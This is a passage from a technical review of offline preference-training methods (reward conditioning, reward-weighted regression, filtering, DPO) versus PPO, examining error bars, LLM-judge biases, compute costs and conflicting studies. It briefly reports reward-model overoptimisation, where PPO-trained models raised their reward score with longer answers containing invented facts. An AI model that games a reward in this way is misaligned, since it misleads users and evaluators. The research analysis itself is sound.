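The wording on PPO changed less than it seems to, because the main text of the first version also describes the results as comparable in places. A bigger problem is that the two versions describe different training data, yet the GPT-4 scores of all five models match to the second decimal place, so a reader can't tell which description applies to the scores. This uncertainty matters most for filtering and RWR, whose results depend directly on the mix of responses in the dataset.

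### How much can 160 prompts settle?

The table of scores has no error bars, but it is possible to estimate them. Suppose that a model's score varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 points. This is an assumption, since the averages alone don't reveal the spread. The standard error of one model's average over 160 prompts is then $2/\sqrt{160} = 0.16$, and the standard error of the difference between two models is

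$$\sqrt{0.16^2 + 0.16^2} \approx 0.22.$$

A spread of 2 points is realistic for a model of this size. *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) measured the sources of variation in MT-Bench scores. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the variances from differences between prompts, differences between repeated answers and remaining noise add up to 3.28, which is a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

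| Gap | Size | Size in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning over PPO | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| SFT over filtering | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| Filtering over RWR | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| PPO over SFT | 0.57 | 2.5 |
| Conditioning over SFT | 0.61 | 2.7 |
| Conditioning over RWR | 1.44 | 6.4 |

By the usual standard, a gap must be about two standard errors wide to count as evidence of a real difference, and the gap between conditioning and PPO is far smaller. Detecting a true difference of 0.04 points would take roughly 19,000 prompts. The separate test sets don't provide that evidence either, because with only 80 prompts each, the standard error rises to 0.32. That is larger than conditioning's lead of 0.23 on the Vicuna questions and PPO's lead of 0.15 on MT-Bench.

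The gap between conditioning and RWR is far too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts. Conditioning and PPO are probably also better than SFT, but the evidence is weaker. Five models make ten possible pairs, so a large gap is more likely to appear somewhere by chance. A strict correction for this raises the threshold from 2 standard errors to 2.8, and neither lead over SFT reaches it.

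A better analysis would follow *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which recommends calculating the difference between two models' scores on each prompt and then taking the standard error of those differences. If both models score low on the same prompts, much of the variation cancels out. With a correlation of 0.5 between two models' scores, the standard error here would fall from 0.22 to 0.16. The leads over SFT would clear even the strict bar, but the 0.04 gap would still be only a quarter of a standard error.

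The correlation may not have been positive in this experiment. Miller expects a positive correlation when models are graded separately, but GPT-4 graded all five answers together and was instructed to distinguish them as much as possible. A judge that follows this instruction may lower one answer's score because another is better, which would reduce the correlation and increase the standard error.

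Later work with the same or similar prompts supports this caution. *OpenRLHF* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on open-source training software with the same first author, compared PPO and DPO models with an SFT model on 160 prompts from the same two benchmarks. The standard error of each win rate was 3.83 percentage points, so even a true win rate of 55% would be hard to tell from 50%. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), another NVIDIA paper, describes the difference between MT-Bench scores of 7.43 and 7.54 as "within noise level". That difference is almost three times the one between conditioning and PPO.

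Better judges have not removed the problem. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ranked ten models on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the main judge. Between four and six of the nine pairs of adjacent models were statistically indistinguishable, mainly because of the limited number of prompts, which would affect even a perfectly consistent judge.

All these estimates concern the choice of prompts and don't measure how much the scores would change if someone trained the same five models again.

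### Five named answers in one prompt

GPT-4 saw all five answers to a question at once. The published template contains instructions to compare them, write a short explanation and then score each one. The criteria include helpfulness, relevance and level of detail. The template lists the answers in order as Assistant DT (for Decision Transformer), PPO, MLE (filtering), RWR and SFT. It also includes an instruction to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

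Such instructions are less reliable than hiding the names and varying the order of the answers. If Hu and colleagues used the template as printed, the answer from conditioning always came first. GPT-4 often favoured the first of two answers at the time, and judging a list can make this bias worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) compares several ways of judging a list of answers in one prompt and finds the most position bias when the judge gives its verdict on the list directly. Shuffling the five answers for each prompt would have spread any advantage from position evenly across the methods.

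The order in the template can't explain the whole result, because SFT came last yet received a higher average score than filtering and RWR. However, conditioning's lead over PPO is so small that a tiny advantage from coming first could have produced it, even if PPO was equal or slightly better.

Names can also bias a language model's scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models score sets of story ideas on a 7-point scale. Sets labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9, while sets labeled "another language model" averaged about 4.5. The model that had actually made the selection had almost no effect on the score. The names of well-known models can have larger effects. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the preference score for Claude's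 outputs dropped from 60% with the correct label to about 18% when they were labeled Gemini.

Neither experiment tested the names of training methods, so the size of any effect from them is unknown. Still, "PPO" and "SFT" are not neutral labels for a model trained on machine-learning papers, which usually present PPO as an improvement on SFT. Using random letters instead would have avoided this possible bias without any downside.

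Scoring the answers together also makes the scores relative. An average answer may look good beside a two-word one and poor beside a detailed one, so the 7.06 for conditioning partly reflects the four models scored alongside it. That score isn't comparable with MT-Bench scores from other papers, which usually come from grading each answer alone. Scores also depend on the judge. Ayyagari found that average MT-Bench scores differed by about 2 points from one judge to another.

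### What the printed answers look like

One of the test questions asks whether job creation or technological progress matters more as automation spreads. The paper prints all five answers, and their lengths differ enormously:

| Method | Length of answer in words | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | about 210 | 8 |
| Conditioning | about 80 | 8.5 |
| Filtering | 23 | 6 |
| SFT | 5 | 5.5 |
| RWR | 2 | 4 |

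The RWR model's complete answer was "Technological progress". The PPO model wrote four numbered points and a conclusion. GPT-4 criticised the RWR answer for being extremely brief and offering no supporting argument.

This is more than the length bias that judges can show, because a two-word answer to that question is less useful than a paragraph. But the large gap between conditioning and RWR in GPT-4's evaluation may partly reflect whether each training method produced a model that writes full answers. The gap might have been much smaller if all five models had written about 80 words. A length-controlled comparison could have tested this, but AlpacaEval's length correction did not yet exist.

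The PPO answer was more than twice as long as the one from conditioning but scored slightly lower, so length doesn't separate these top two models in the same way.

In a second example, the judge couldn't check the answers. The models were asked to work out, step by step, how many text messages people send worldwide each minute. The conditioned model answered 200 million, citing a report by the International Telecommunication Union, and then moved on to mobile data traffic. The PPO model listed facts, including a figure of 70 billion messages a day, but didn't work out the number per minute. Dividing by the 1,440 minutes in a day gives about 49 million, roughly a quarter of the conditioned model's answer, so at most one of the two figures can be right.

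GPT-4 scored the conditioned model's answer 9 and the PPO model's answer 7. Its explanation lists the first answer's strengths as relying on a report and guiding the reader through the reasoning, although the answer contains no calculation. Its criticism that the PPO answer does not tie its facts together is fair. The explanation does not address whether the number in either answer is correct.

The human ranking doesn't correct for this, because the raters ignored truthfulness too. Hu and colleagues explain that their reward model's training data emphasised helpfulness, so they judged answers only on richness of content, clarity of presentation and friendliness of tone. This is a reasonable test of whether each method produced what the reward model was trained to reward, but a confidently stated fabrication could have earned full marks from both the raters and GPT-4. The high correlation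 between the two rankings may partly reflect a shared preference for detailed answers.

In the first version, Hu and colleagues describe the ranking as their own manual review. They don't mention hiding which model wrote each answer. They also don't say how many people ranked each answer, so readers can't calculate how often the raters agreed.

In the third example, a medieval knight introduces himself at a royal banquet. Conditioning and PPO both scored 8, filtering and RWR scored 7, and SFT scored 2. RWR evidently didn't always give minimal answers.

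These three examples aren't representative of the full test of 160 prompts. In the examples, conditioning beats PPO by an average of 0.83 points, compared with 0.04 in the full test. Filtering beats SFT by 1.7 points in the examples but scored 0.40 lower than SFT in the full test. The examples are useful for seeing what the judge rewarded, but not for estimating how often each method won.

### Why did RWR do worst?

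The most likely explanation for RWR's low score is its setting of $\beta$, though nobody has tested this on the same data. At $\beta = 5$, a response with a reward of 2.5 counted only about 2.7 times as much as one with a reward of −2.5, whereas at $\beta = 1$ it would have counted about 148 times as much ($e^5$).

To see what this does to training, assume that the rescaled rewards followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Weighting by $\exp(r/\beta)$ then raises the average reward of the training data by $1/\beta$:

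| Training | Average reward of the imitated responses | Share of the weight on above-average responses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal imitation of everything | 0 | 50% |
| RWR, $\beta = 5$ | 0.20 | 58% |
| RWR, $\beta = 1$ | 1.00 | 84% |
| Filtering above 0 | 0.80 | 100% |

At $\beta = 5$, about 42% of the training weight still went to responses that the reward model scored below average, so RWR was close to ordinary fine-tuning on a dataset that included rejected responses. If those responses were typically worse or shorter than the demonstrations used to train the SFT model, imitating them would lower the model's score below the SFT model's. RWR did score 0.83 points below SFT.

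The order of the offline methods fits this explanation. Filtering imitated much better responses than RWR and scored 0.43 points higher. Conditioning also trained on the bad responses, but it had a label to tell them apart from the good ones, and it scored highest of all. (Later studies of conditioning have had conflicting results.)

However, filtering's score is a reason to doubt that $\beta$ was the only problem. Under the same assumption, filtering's training data had an average reward of 0.80, not far below the 1.00 that RWR would have had with $\beta = 1$. Yet GPT-4 scored filtering below SFT on average. A smaller $\beta$ might have raised RWR only to about the level of filtering, still below SFT. Something about the dataset may have held both methods back, such as a large number of short answers or a reward model that sometimes scored short answers higher.

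Greedy decoding could be part of the problem. Hu and colleagues used it to generate training responses because their 8-billion-parameter model gave better responses that way than with random sampling. But greedy decoding gives only one response per prompt, so a low weight on a bad response can't shift the model towards a better one. Sampling several responses to each prompt would have allowed RWR to give the better ones more weight.

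Results from other settings are mixed on how much $\beta$ matters. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) tested weighted training of reward models, using a similar parameter that makes the weights more uniform as it rises. Accuracy was 60.3% when the parameter was 0.25, peaked at 63.8% at 1.1 and fell slightly at values of 2.0 and above. The weights in that paper applied to preference pairs and depended on confidence, so the best value doesn't transfer to RWR, but the drop at higher values is consistent with the idea that weights can be too uniform.

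In simulated control tasks, by contrast, *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the equivalent parameter in advantage-weighted regression, a close relative of RWR, and found little or no effect on performance. Repeating the NVIDIA experiment with $\beta$ at 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and everything else unchanged, would test the parameter's effect directly. Until someone does that, the result is evidence against RWR only at one weak setting.

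### What the cost comparison measured

PPO took 730 A100 GPU hours. In the second version of the paper, conditioning took 65 hours, about 9% as much. In the first version, filtering took 52.5 hours, RWR took 89 and conditioning took 90, including the time to generate and score the training responses. Filtering took the least time, probably because it trained only on the responses that passed the threshold.

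Hu and colleagues give three reasons for the difference in the first version. PPO's models had to wait for one another, which left some GPUs idle. PPO also had to generate 100,000 responses, three times as many as the offline methods needed. Because PPO needed more memory, its policy was split across four GPUs during generation, which is less efficient than running on one.

Only the second reason comes from the choice between online and offline training, and even that depends on how many of the offline dataset's responses are taken from elsewhere. The other two depend on the software. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their PPO system was at an early stage and not optimised for speed. They had merged some GPU operations to speed up generation but had not yet added techniques such as asynchronous generation.

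NVIDIA's software improved considerably within a year. Shen and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with PPO and then removed one optimisation at a time. Each training step took 6.93 times as long without the specialised generation engine, and 1.54 times as long without asynchronous requests between the policy and the value model. These factors come from a larger model on newer GPUs, so the 730 hours can't simply be divided by them, but they show how much PPO's training time depends on engineering.

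*OpenRLHF* allows a closer comparison, because its smallest model had 7 billion parameters. One pass of PPO over 1,024 prompts took 471 seconds on 16 A800 GPUs, which are similar to A100s. At that rate, 100,000 prompts would take about 205 GPU hours. This is still three times the 65 GPU hours for conditioning, but in the 2023 comparison PPO needed eleven times as much compute. The estimate is rough, since response lengths also affect the time. It may also understate the gap, because faster generation would speed up the offline methods too.

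These figures exclude the search for good settings. With an offline method, a developer can generate and score the dataset once, then try several values of $\beta$ or several thresholds by repeating only the fine-tuning. Each new PPO setting requires a new round of generation. The offline methods' advantage could therefore be larger over many trials than in a single run.

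## Why does reward conditioning do well in some studies and badly in others?

In NVIDIA's comparison, reward conditioning did about as well as PPO. Two other studies from 2023 also tested both methods. Reward conditioning scored below the SFT model it started from in one study and beat PPO on all three datasets in the other. The studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they are evidence against some explanations. The most likely explanation concerns what the reward labels meant.

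### AlpacaFarm: conditioning comes last

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, which uses language models to simulate human labellers so that researchers can compare training methods. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an open model, on 10,000 demonstrations. The resulting supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model then wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and simulated annotators chose the better response in each pair.

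There were 13 annotators, which combined three OpenAI models with different prompts and examples. Dubois and colleagues also flipped 25% of the training labels at random, to imitate the inconsistency of people. For the test, the annotators compared each trained model's responses to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model, without the flipping. Some methods were also trained on human labels and judged by people:

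| Method | How it uses the feedback | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Generates responses and scores them with a reward model | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | Trains on the pairs | 46.8% | not tested |
| Best-of-1024 | Picks the SFT model's highest-scoring response, without further training | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | Imitates the highest-scoring of several responses | 41.9% | 45.7% |
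| SFT | Does not use it | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Filtering | Imitates the preferred response in each pair | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Quark | Imitates the highest-scoring group of new responses | 35.6% | not tested |
| Binary reward conditioning | Imitates both responses, with a marker for preferred or not | 32.4% | not tested |

Reward conditioning trails PPO by about six standard errors, so chance variation in the prompts does not explain the gap. It trails SFT by only 1.8 standard errors, so it is less certain that conditioning made the model worse.

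The simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person did so 66% of the time. The simulated and human rankings had a correlation of 0.98 across eleven models, or 0.94 across only the models that Dubois and colleagues trained themselves. This is good evidence for the simulator in general. But reward conditioning and Quark did so badly in development that people never evaluated them, so their places at the bottom are based only on simulated judgements.

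The simulator also reproduced overoptimisation. As PPO trained for longer, or best-of-n chose from more responses, the reward model's score kept rising while the win rate rose and then fell. The same happened with human labels. It did not happen when a single GPT-4 prompt supplied consistent labels, and further tests showed that the flipped labels caused most of the effect. PPO's win rate usually peaked after 40 to 80 of its 390 training steps, so its high ranking depends partly on stopping early.

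Responses grew much longer during PPO training. They averaged 278 characters for the SFT model, 638 after 20 PPO steps on simulated preferences, and 863 after 80. The extra text was not always true. When asked who made Berlin, the SFT model credited the German people in one sentence, while a PPO model wrote a long history with invented tribes and a Roman conquest. People preferred the longer of two responses 62% of the time, and simulated annotators 64%, so some of PPO's lead probably comes from length. Dubois and colleagues don't report an average length for the conditioned model, so we can't tell how much.

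### Customer-service dialogue: conditioning beats PPO

In *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation*, Sodhi, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained models to suggest an agent's next reply to a customer. Their main model, DistilGPT2, had 82 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as LLaMA 7B. The datasets covered retail customer service (ABCD), travel and restaurant bookings (MultiWOZ 2.2) and cinema tickets (TaskMaster-3).

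The reward was similarity to what the human agent had actually written. A reply earned 1 if its BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, reached 0.6, and 0 otherwise. For each point in a conversation, the offline dataset contained the human reply and five replies from the SFT model. Conditioning, which Sodhi and colleagues call a Decision Transformer, used one marker for each of the two rewards. The table gives the share of test replies that earned the reward:

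| Dataset | SFT | Conditioning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 27.6% | 31.4% | 27.4% |
| MultiWOZ 2.2 | 13.0% | 17.6% | 14.7% |
| TaskMaster-3 | 44.6% | 46.5% | 45.2% |

Sodhi and colleagues write that PPO beat SFT, but on ABCD it scored slightly lower. They attribute PPO's weak performance to the difficulty of exploring a large vocabulary and the strong KL penalty it needed. However, a weaker penalty should allow a higher reward, and in their tests the reward fell as the penalty weakened: 27.9% with a KL coefficient of 0.4, 27.4% with 0.2 and 25.9% with 0.1. The SFT model incurs no KL penalty, so a policy that scores below it is not the best solution to PPO's objective. PPO's training probably went wrong, so this is a weak test of what PPO can do.

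The reward is also narrow because it measures similarity to one human reply, so it may give no credit to a different reply that is also sensible. For example, when a customer asked for a hotel that night, the human agent sensibly asked about price, and the conditioned model asked about location, which was also sensible. A model trained this way learns to predict what an agent would write. This is useful for suggesting replies, but it is different from learning which of several good answers people prefer.

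Five annotators rated both offline methods, filtering and conditioning, above SFT by more than chance would explain. They scored replies to 100 ABCD examples from 1 to 3, without knowing which model wrote them. For similarity to the human reply, SFT averaged 1.98, filtering 2.27 and conditioning 2.36. For relevance to the conversation, the averages were 2.62, 2.78 and 2.85. In one conversation about an out-of-stock item, the customer had already said he didn't know his account ID. The SFT and filtering models still generated requests for it, while the conditioned model generated a promise to notify the purchasing department, like the human agent's. The human study left out PPO, so only automatic measures show conditioning ahead of PPO.

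ILQL, which adds a learned value estimate to a language model, worked best as a ranker, choosing one of several replies generated by the SFT model. On ABCD, its choices earned the reward 28.5% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the filtering model's choices and 25.7% for the conditioned model's. On TaskMaster-3, ILQL and conditioning were almost level, at 43.9% and 44.2%.

Sodhi and colleagues also tried collecting new data during training, using a method from *Quark* (2022). Quark generates responses with the current model, sorts them into groups by reward, trains the model on them with a marker for each group, and repeats. With 20% of the ABCD data, Quark and conditioning performed about equally in the early passes, but Quark was ahead by the end of the fifth pass. Fresh responses therefore helped conditioning in the same setting where PPO, which also uses fresh responses, failed to improve.

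### Two markers can be enough

AlpacaFarm used only two markers, while NVIDIA's version used numbers. Sodhi and colleagues got good results with two markers, so coarser labels alone probably don't explain AlpacaFarm's worse results.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) trained models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens, with a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence or line of code. The three separate goals were to avoid offensive language, to avoid personal information, and to follow the Python style guide. Marking these short segments worked much better than marking whole documents.

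Conditioning reduced the average toxicity score to 0.0011, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining. Across the three goals, conditioning was the only method that no other method beat on both unwanted content and general ability. Filtering produced slightly better code style but lost more ability. RWR did poorly, as it had in NVIDIA's comparison.

Conditioning also worked, though less well, when Korbak and colleagues introduced the markers late. For personal information, the score was 0.0013 with markers throughout training and 0.0018 with markers only in the second half. They also tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but left it out because it performed worse than the supervised methods. Their paper therefore supports conditioning over RWR but doesn't compare conditioning with PPO.

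| Study | Markers | Who wrote the scored responses | Source of the labels | Conditioning against its baseline | Conditioning against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Numbers | A mixture | Reward model | Better than SFT | Equal |
| Dubois and colleagues | Two | The SFT model | Choices between two responses, 25% flipped | Worse than SFT | Worse |
| Sodhi and colleagues | Two | The SFT model and a person | Similarity to a human reply | Better than SFT | Better |
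| Korbak and colleagues | Two | Mostly people | Classifier or program | Better than ordinary pretraining | Not reported |

Finer labels don't guarantee success either. In preliminary tests for AlpacaFarm, Quark did better when trained only on the highest-scoring group of responses than when trained on all the groups, each with its own marker. The published result comes from the top-group version, which is closer to repeated filtering than to conditioning because every response has the same marker.

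### What did a good label mean?

The number of markers matters less than what each one tells the model. In AlpacaFarm, the positive marker meant only that a response had beaten one other response from the same model. Half of all responses win such a contest, so Bayes' rule gives the ideal conditioned policy as

$$\pi(y \mid x, \text{win}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(\text{win} \mid x, y)}{1/2}.$$

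Responses win half of their comparisons on average, and no response can win more than all of them, so conditioning on a win can at most double the chance of any response. The resulting distribution is the same as generating two responses and keeping the better one. With the flipped labels, the best possible response wins only 75% of the time and the worst still wins 25%, so the increase is at most a factor of 1.5. If all the annotators ranked responses in the same way, a perfectly trained conditioned model would beat the SFT model only 58% of the time.

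DPO was trained on the same kind of labels, but it can amplify the preferences in them. Suppose the best response beats the worst in 75% of the recorded labels, which is odds of 3 to 1. Conditioning raises the probability of the best response relative to the worst by a factor of 3. DPO's loss is lowest when this factor is $3^{1/\beta}$. With the $\beta$ of 0.1 that Dubois and colleagues used, that is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. Real training stops far short of this, but the calculation shows how DPO could gain ten points from labels that could help conditioning very little.

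This explains why conditioning gained so little, but not why it did worse than SFT. Filtering, which imitates only the preferred responses, has the same ideal solution as conditioning on the positive marker, and it didn't improve on SFT either. With human labels, it lowered the win rate from 44.3% to 37.9%. The marker itself is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Both methods trained the SFT model to imitate its own randomly sampled responses after very weak selection, and this imitation may have added more errors than the selection removed. Expert iteration used the same kind of imitation with much stronger selection, typically the best of 16 responses, and reached a win rate of 41.9%.

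The labels in the other studies were more informative than AlpacaFarm's. Only 13% of the SFT model's replies on MultiWOZ earned the reward, so asking for a rewarded reply was a stronger request than asking for the better of two. The label also meant the same thing for every reply, and nobody flipped it at random. This explanation could be tested directly by scoring AlpacaFarm's response pairs with its own reward model, conditioning on the top tenth, and leaving everything else unchanged. Dubois and colleagues had everything they needed to run this test but didn't report doing so.

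### Which other explanations survive?

Differences in how well each group tuned PPO could explain why the studies rank conditioning and PPO differently. PPO gained 10 points over SFT in AlpacaFarm and almost nothing on ABCD. But PPO tuning can't explain why conditioning did worse than SFT in AlpacaFarm and better than SFT in the dialogue study, because that comparison doesn't involve PPO.

The source of the responses is harder to rule out as an explanation. In all three studies where conditioning did well, at least some of the scored text did not come from the starting model. In the dialogue study, every human reply earned the reward, so the positive marker partly indicated that a person had written the reply. But when Sodhi and colleagues raised the filtering threshold until only the human replies were left, the model did about as well as SFT, so those replies alone can't account for the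 gain. They may still have helped in combination with the model's own successes.

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference between conditioning and PPO in AlpacaFarm. Conditioning trained on 20,000 labelled responses, and PPO generated about 20,500 in 40 steps. The amount of data may matter more for the choice between conditioning and filtering, because filtering discards the low-reward responses. On MultiWOZ, conditioning scored 17.0% and filtering 15.0% with a fifth of the offline data, but with four fifths, conditioning scored 17.1% and filtering 17.9%. On the other two datasets, conditioning kept a small lead with both amounts of data. Its lead on ABCD shrank from 1.4 percentage points with DistilGPT2 to 0.3 with a version of GPT-2 four times the size.

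The type of reward could also matter. The similarity reward was an exact formula, the same in training and testing, so PPO had no reward-model errors to exploit. That should have helped PPO, so its failure there looks even more like a training problem. No study varied the type of reward while keeping the data and model fixed, so its effect on conditioning is unknown.

### Good outcomes and lucky ones

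Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what conditioning needs in order to succeed. Their analysis covers tasks with a sequence of decisions and a total reward, called the return. Suppose there are $H$ steps and each has a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest probability, over all starting points, that the data contains the requested return. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest chance that an action leads to something other than its usual result. If the target falls by each reward as it arrives, then with unlimited data

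$$\text{requested return} - \text{achieved return} \;\le\; \varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2.$$

When an action always has the same result, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the model achieves any return it is conditioned on, provided that return appears in the data. When results vary, the model can fail to distinguish good decisions from lucky ones.

Suppose one action always earns 0.9 and another earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Only the second action has ever produced a reward of 1, so a conditioned model asked for that reward always chooses the second action and earns 0.1 on average. Requesting 0.9 would fix this case, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give a case in which no requested reward leads to the best policy.

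Text generation is predictable in this sense because adding the same token to the same sentence always produces the same longer sentence. A reward model also always gives the same response the same score. Noisy labels violate this condition because a poor response sometimes gets a good label by luck. AlpacaFarm flipped the labels on a quarter of its data, whereas the similarity reward in the dialogue study was fixed once the human reply was known.

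High-reward examples must also be common enough to learn from. If a task takes five steps and each step is done well in a tenth of the attempts in the data, independently of the others, only one attempt in 100,000 gets all five right. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed a task of $H$ steps, with no randomness in its results, where conditioning needs roughly $10^{H/2}$ attempts to find a good policy, or ten billion for 20 steps. Filtering has a similar problem. Methods that estimate the value of each step can avoid it, because they need good examples of individual steps but not of the whole sequence.

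### Why conversations are harder than single answers

Value-based methods can combine the good parts of different attempts, which researchers call stitching. For example, a dataset might contain two kinds of support conversation. In the first, the assistant asks a useful question about the fault but then gives bad advice, so the conversation earns a reward of 0. In the second, the customer describes the fault fully at the start and the assistant gives good advice, which earns a reward of 1. The best approach to a vague customer is to ask the question and then give the good advice, but the assistant never does both in the same conversation.

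A value-based method can learn that a full description leads to a high reward, and therefore that asking for one is worthwhile. Reward conditioning learns only that conversations with vague customers earned 0, so it has no example of such a customer that matches a request for a reward of 1.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether reward-conditioned models can combine parts of separate attempts, using a simulated object that had to move around a wall to reach a goal. The data showed the first and second halves of the route in separate attempts. The Decision Transformer failed completely, even on the easier of two datasets, because it takes the whole history as input and every attempt in the data that began at the start missed the goal. A simpler conditioned model that took only the current position as input solved the easier dataset but failed on the harder one, which included attempts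 that set off in the wrong direction. Language models also take the whole history as input, although pretraining may help them recognise when two different conversations have reached the same situation.

When the task is a single answer, there are usually fewer opportunities to stitch together parts of different responses. Once two responses differ by one token, their full texts can never match again, so a method has no later point at which to switch from one to the other. For this reason, Sodhi and colleagues expected conditioning and ILQL to perform similarly on single replies. The dataset can also contain a complete good answer, which conditioning can learn to reproduce directly. Long answers are an intermediate case, because one response may have a good plan and another a good conclusion.

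In a conversation, the assistant makes decisions between the user's replies, and several of those decisions may have to go well together. Success can also depend on what the user happens to say. If a customer volunteers an order number, the conversation can succeed even though the assistant never asked for it, and conditioning on success would then teach the model not to ask. The dialogue study doesn't test this, because each reward depended on a single reply.

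### Reward-weighted training on whole conversations

Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025) used a different offline method in *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization*. They multiplied the SFT loss on all of the assistant's turns by the reward for the whole conversation. An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, gives detailed results.

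The weights were the rewards themselves, from 0 to 1, instead of the exponentials used in RWR, so a conversation that scored 0 had no influence. In a second version, Mukherjee and colleagues generated three conversations for each task and standardised their rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Conversations that scored below the average for their task then had negative weights. Standardising also makes rewards comparable across easy and hard prompts, but the objective is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the expected reward.

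They trained Llama 3.1 8B on six question-answering datasets, with GPT-4o's overall score for each conversation as the reward. The baselines were the untrained model, two versions of filtering and two of DPO, one of which compared alternative replies at each step. All the trained models used the same sampled conversations. In one setting the model had to write out its reasoning between tags, and in the other it just answered. Average accuracy over the six datasets was:

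| Method | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward weighting, standardised | 65.9% | 66.2% |
| Reward weighting | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Filtering (STaR-GATE) | 57.3% | 64.1% |
| Filtering, second version (STaR-GATE-D) | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| DPO at each step | 56.3% | 48.6% |
| DPO on the final response | 56.0% | 49.1% |
| Untrained model | 28.6% | 34.6% |

The standard error of a difference between two of these averages is about 2 points. Standardised weighting clearly beats filtering when the model writes out its reasoning, but its 2.1-point lead without reasoning could be chance. Unstandardised weighting and the first version of filtering are level without reasoning. The results also vary between datasets. On mathematics tutoring dialogues without reasoning, for example, DPO on the final response scored 21.0% and standardised weighting scored 9.7%.

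The gains over the untrained model are probably inflated. The untrained model scored exactly 0% on the mathematics dialogues, which suggests that its answers often failed to match the expected format. Training also didn't always raise the reward it was meant to raise. On database questions with reasoning, accuracy rose from 20% for the untrained model to 65% with standardised weighting, but the overall score from GPT-4o fell from 5.65 to 4.87 out of 10.

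These results show that weighting by reward can work well, despite RWR's poor results in the NVIDIA and pretraining studies. Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test conditioning or PPO, so the results don't show how weighting compares with either. The conversations were also simpler than real ones, because the simulated user always asked for a solution, then encouraged the model to think harder, then requested a final answer, whatever the model had written. Since the user's behaviour never varied, it didn't introduce the kind of luck that misleads conditioning. The method also gave every turn in a conversation the same weight, so a good first step counted for little if a bad answer followed. This means it can't stitch conversations together either.

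## Does DPO match PPO?

In theory, DPO and PPO have the same ideal policy, but two large comparisons from 2024 both found PPO ahead, by margins of less than one point to more than 40. The largest gap shrank considerably when the researchers gave DPO a better starting model and cleaner data. Leading open recipes such as Olmo 3 now use DPO first and then an online method, usually a form of GRPO instead of PPO.

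### A response that nobody compared

When Xu and colleagues ran their study, DPO models often had the best results on academic benchmarks, while ChatGPT relied on PPO. They began with theory. They proved that every policy PPO can reach, using a reward model that fits the preference data as well as possible, also minimises DPO's loss. DPO's loss has other minimisers as well, and they gave an example with three possible responses:

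| | First response | Second response | Third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy that minimises DPO's loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's solution | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The dataset contains one preference pair, in which the first response beat the second. If the policy gives these responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

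The DPO loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not, so the policy can put 90% of its probability on a third response that was never compared with another. PPO's solution gives that response no probability because the reference model gives it none.

The example makes two assumptions, and the second matters much more than the first. The first is that training reaches $b = 0$, which would require an infinitely large change in the ratio of the two probabilities. This is unrealistic, but the example doesn't depend on it, because even at a finite ratio the loss wouldn't determine how much probability the third response gets.

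A more important assumption is that the reference model gives the third response exactly zero probability. A real language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small. Suppose the reference model gave the third response a probability of 0.1%, and the reward model mistakenly scored it one point above the first response and two above the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, PPO's ideal policy would choose the third response about 98% of the time. PPO is therefore safe in the example because of an assumption that doesn't hold for real models.

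The example also doesn't show that DPO training would reach the bad policy. Suppose the model had one adjustable score for each response and converted the scores to probabilities with a softmax. A DPO update would raise the first response's score, lower the second's by the same amount and leave the third's unchanged. If the first two responses were initially equally likely, the third would become less likely.

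The third response can gain probability if the reference model gives the rejected response a much higher probability than the chosen one. Suppose the chosen response starts at 1%, the rejected one at 89% and the third at 10%. By the time the first two are equally likely, the third has risen to 35%, and it falls only if training continues past that point. In a real network, responses also share parameters, so an update that makes one response more likely can do the same for similar responses.

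Xu and colleagues tested this with small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response from 11% to 23%, even though that response was missing from the preference data. The reward model also gave some missing responses scores that were too high, but the KL penalty kept PPO from favouring them. This is better evidence than the three-response example because the reference probability wasn't zero, but the experiment was tiny.

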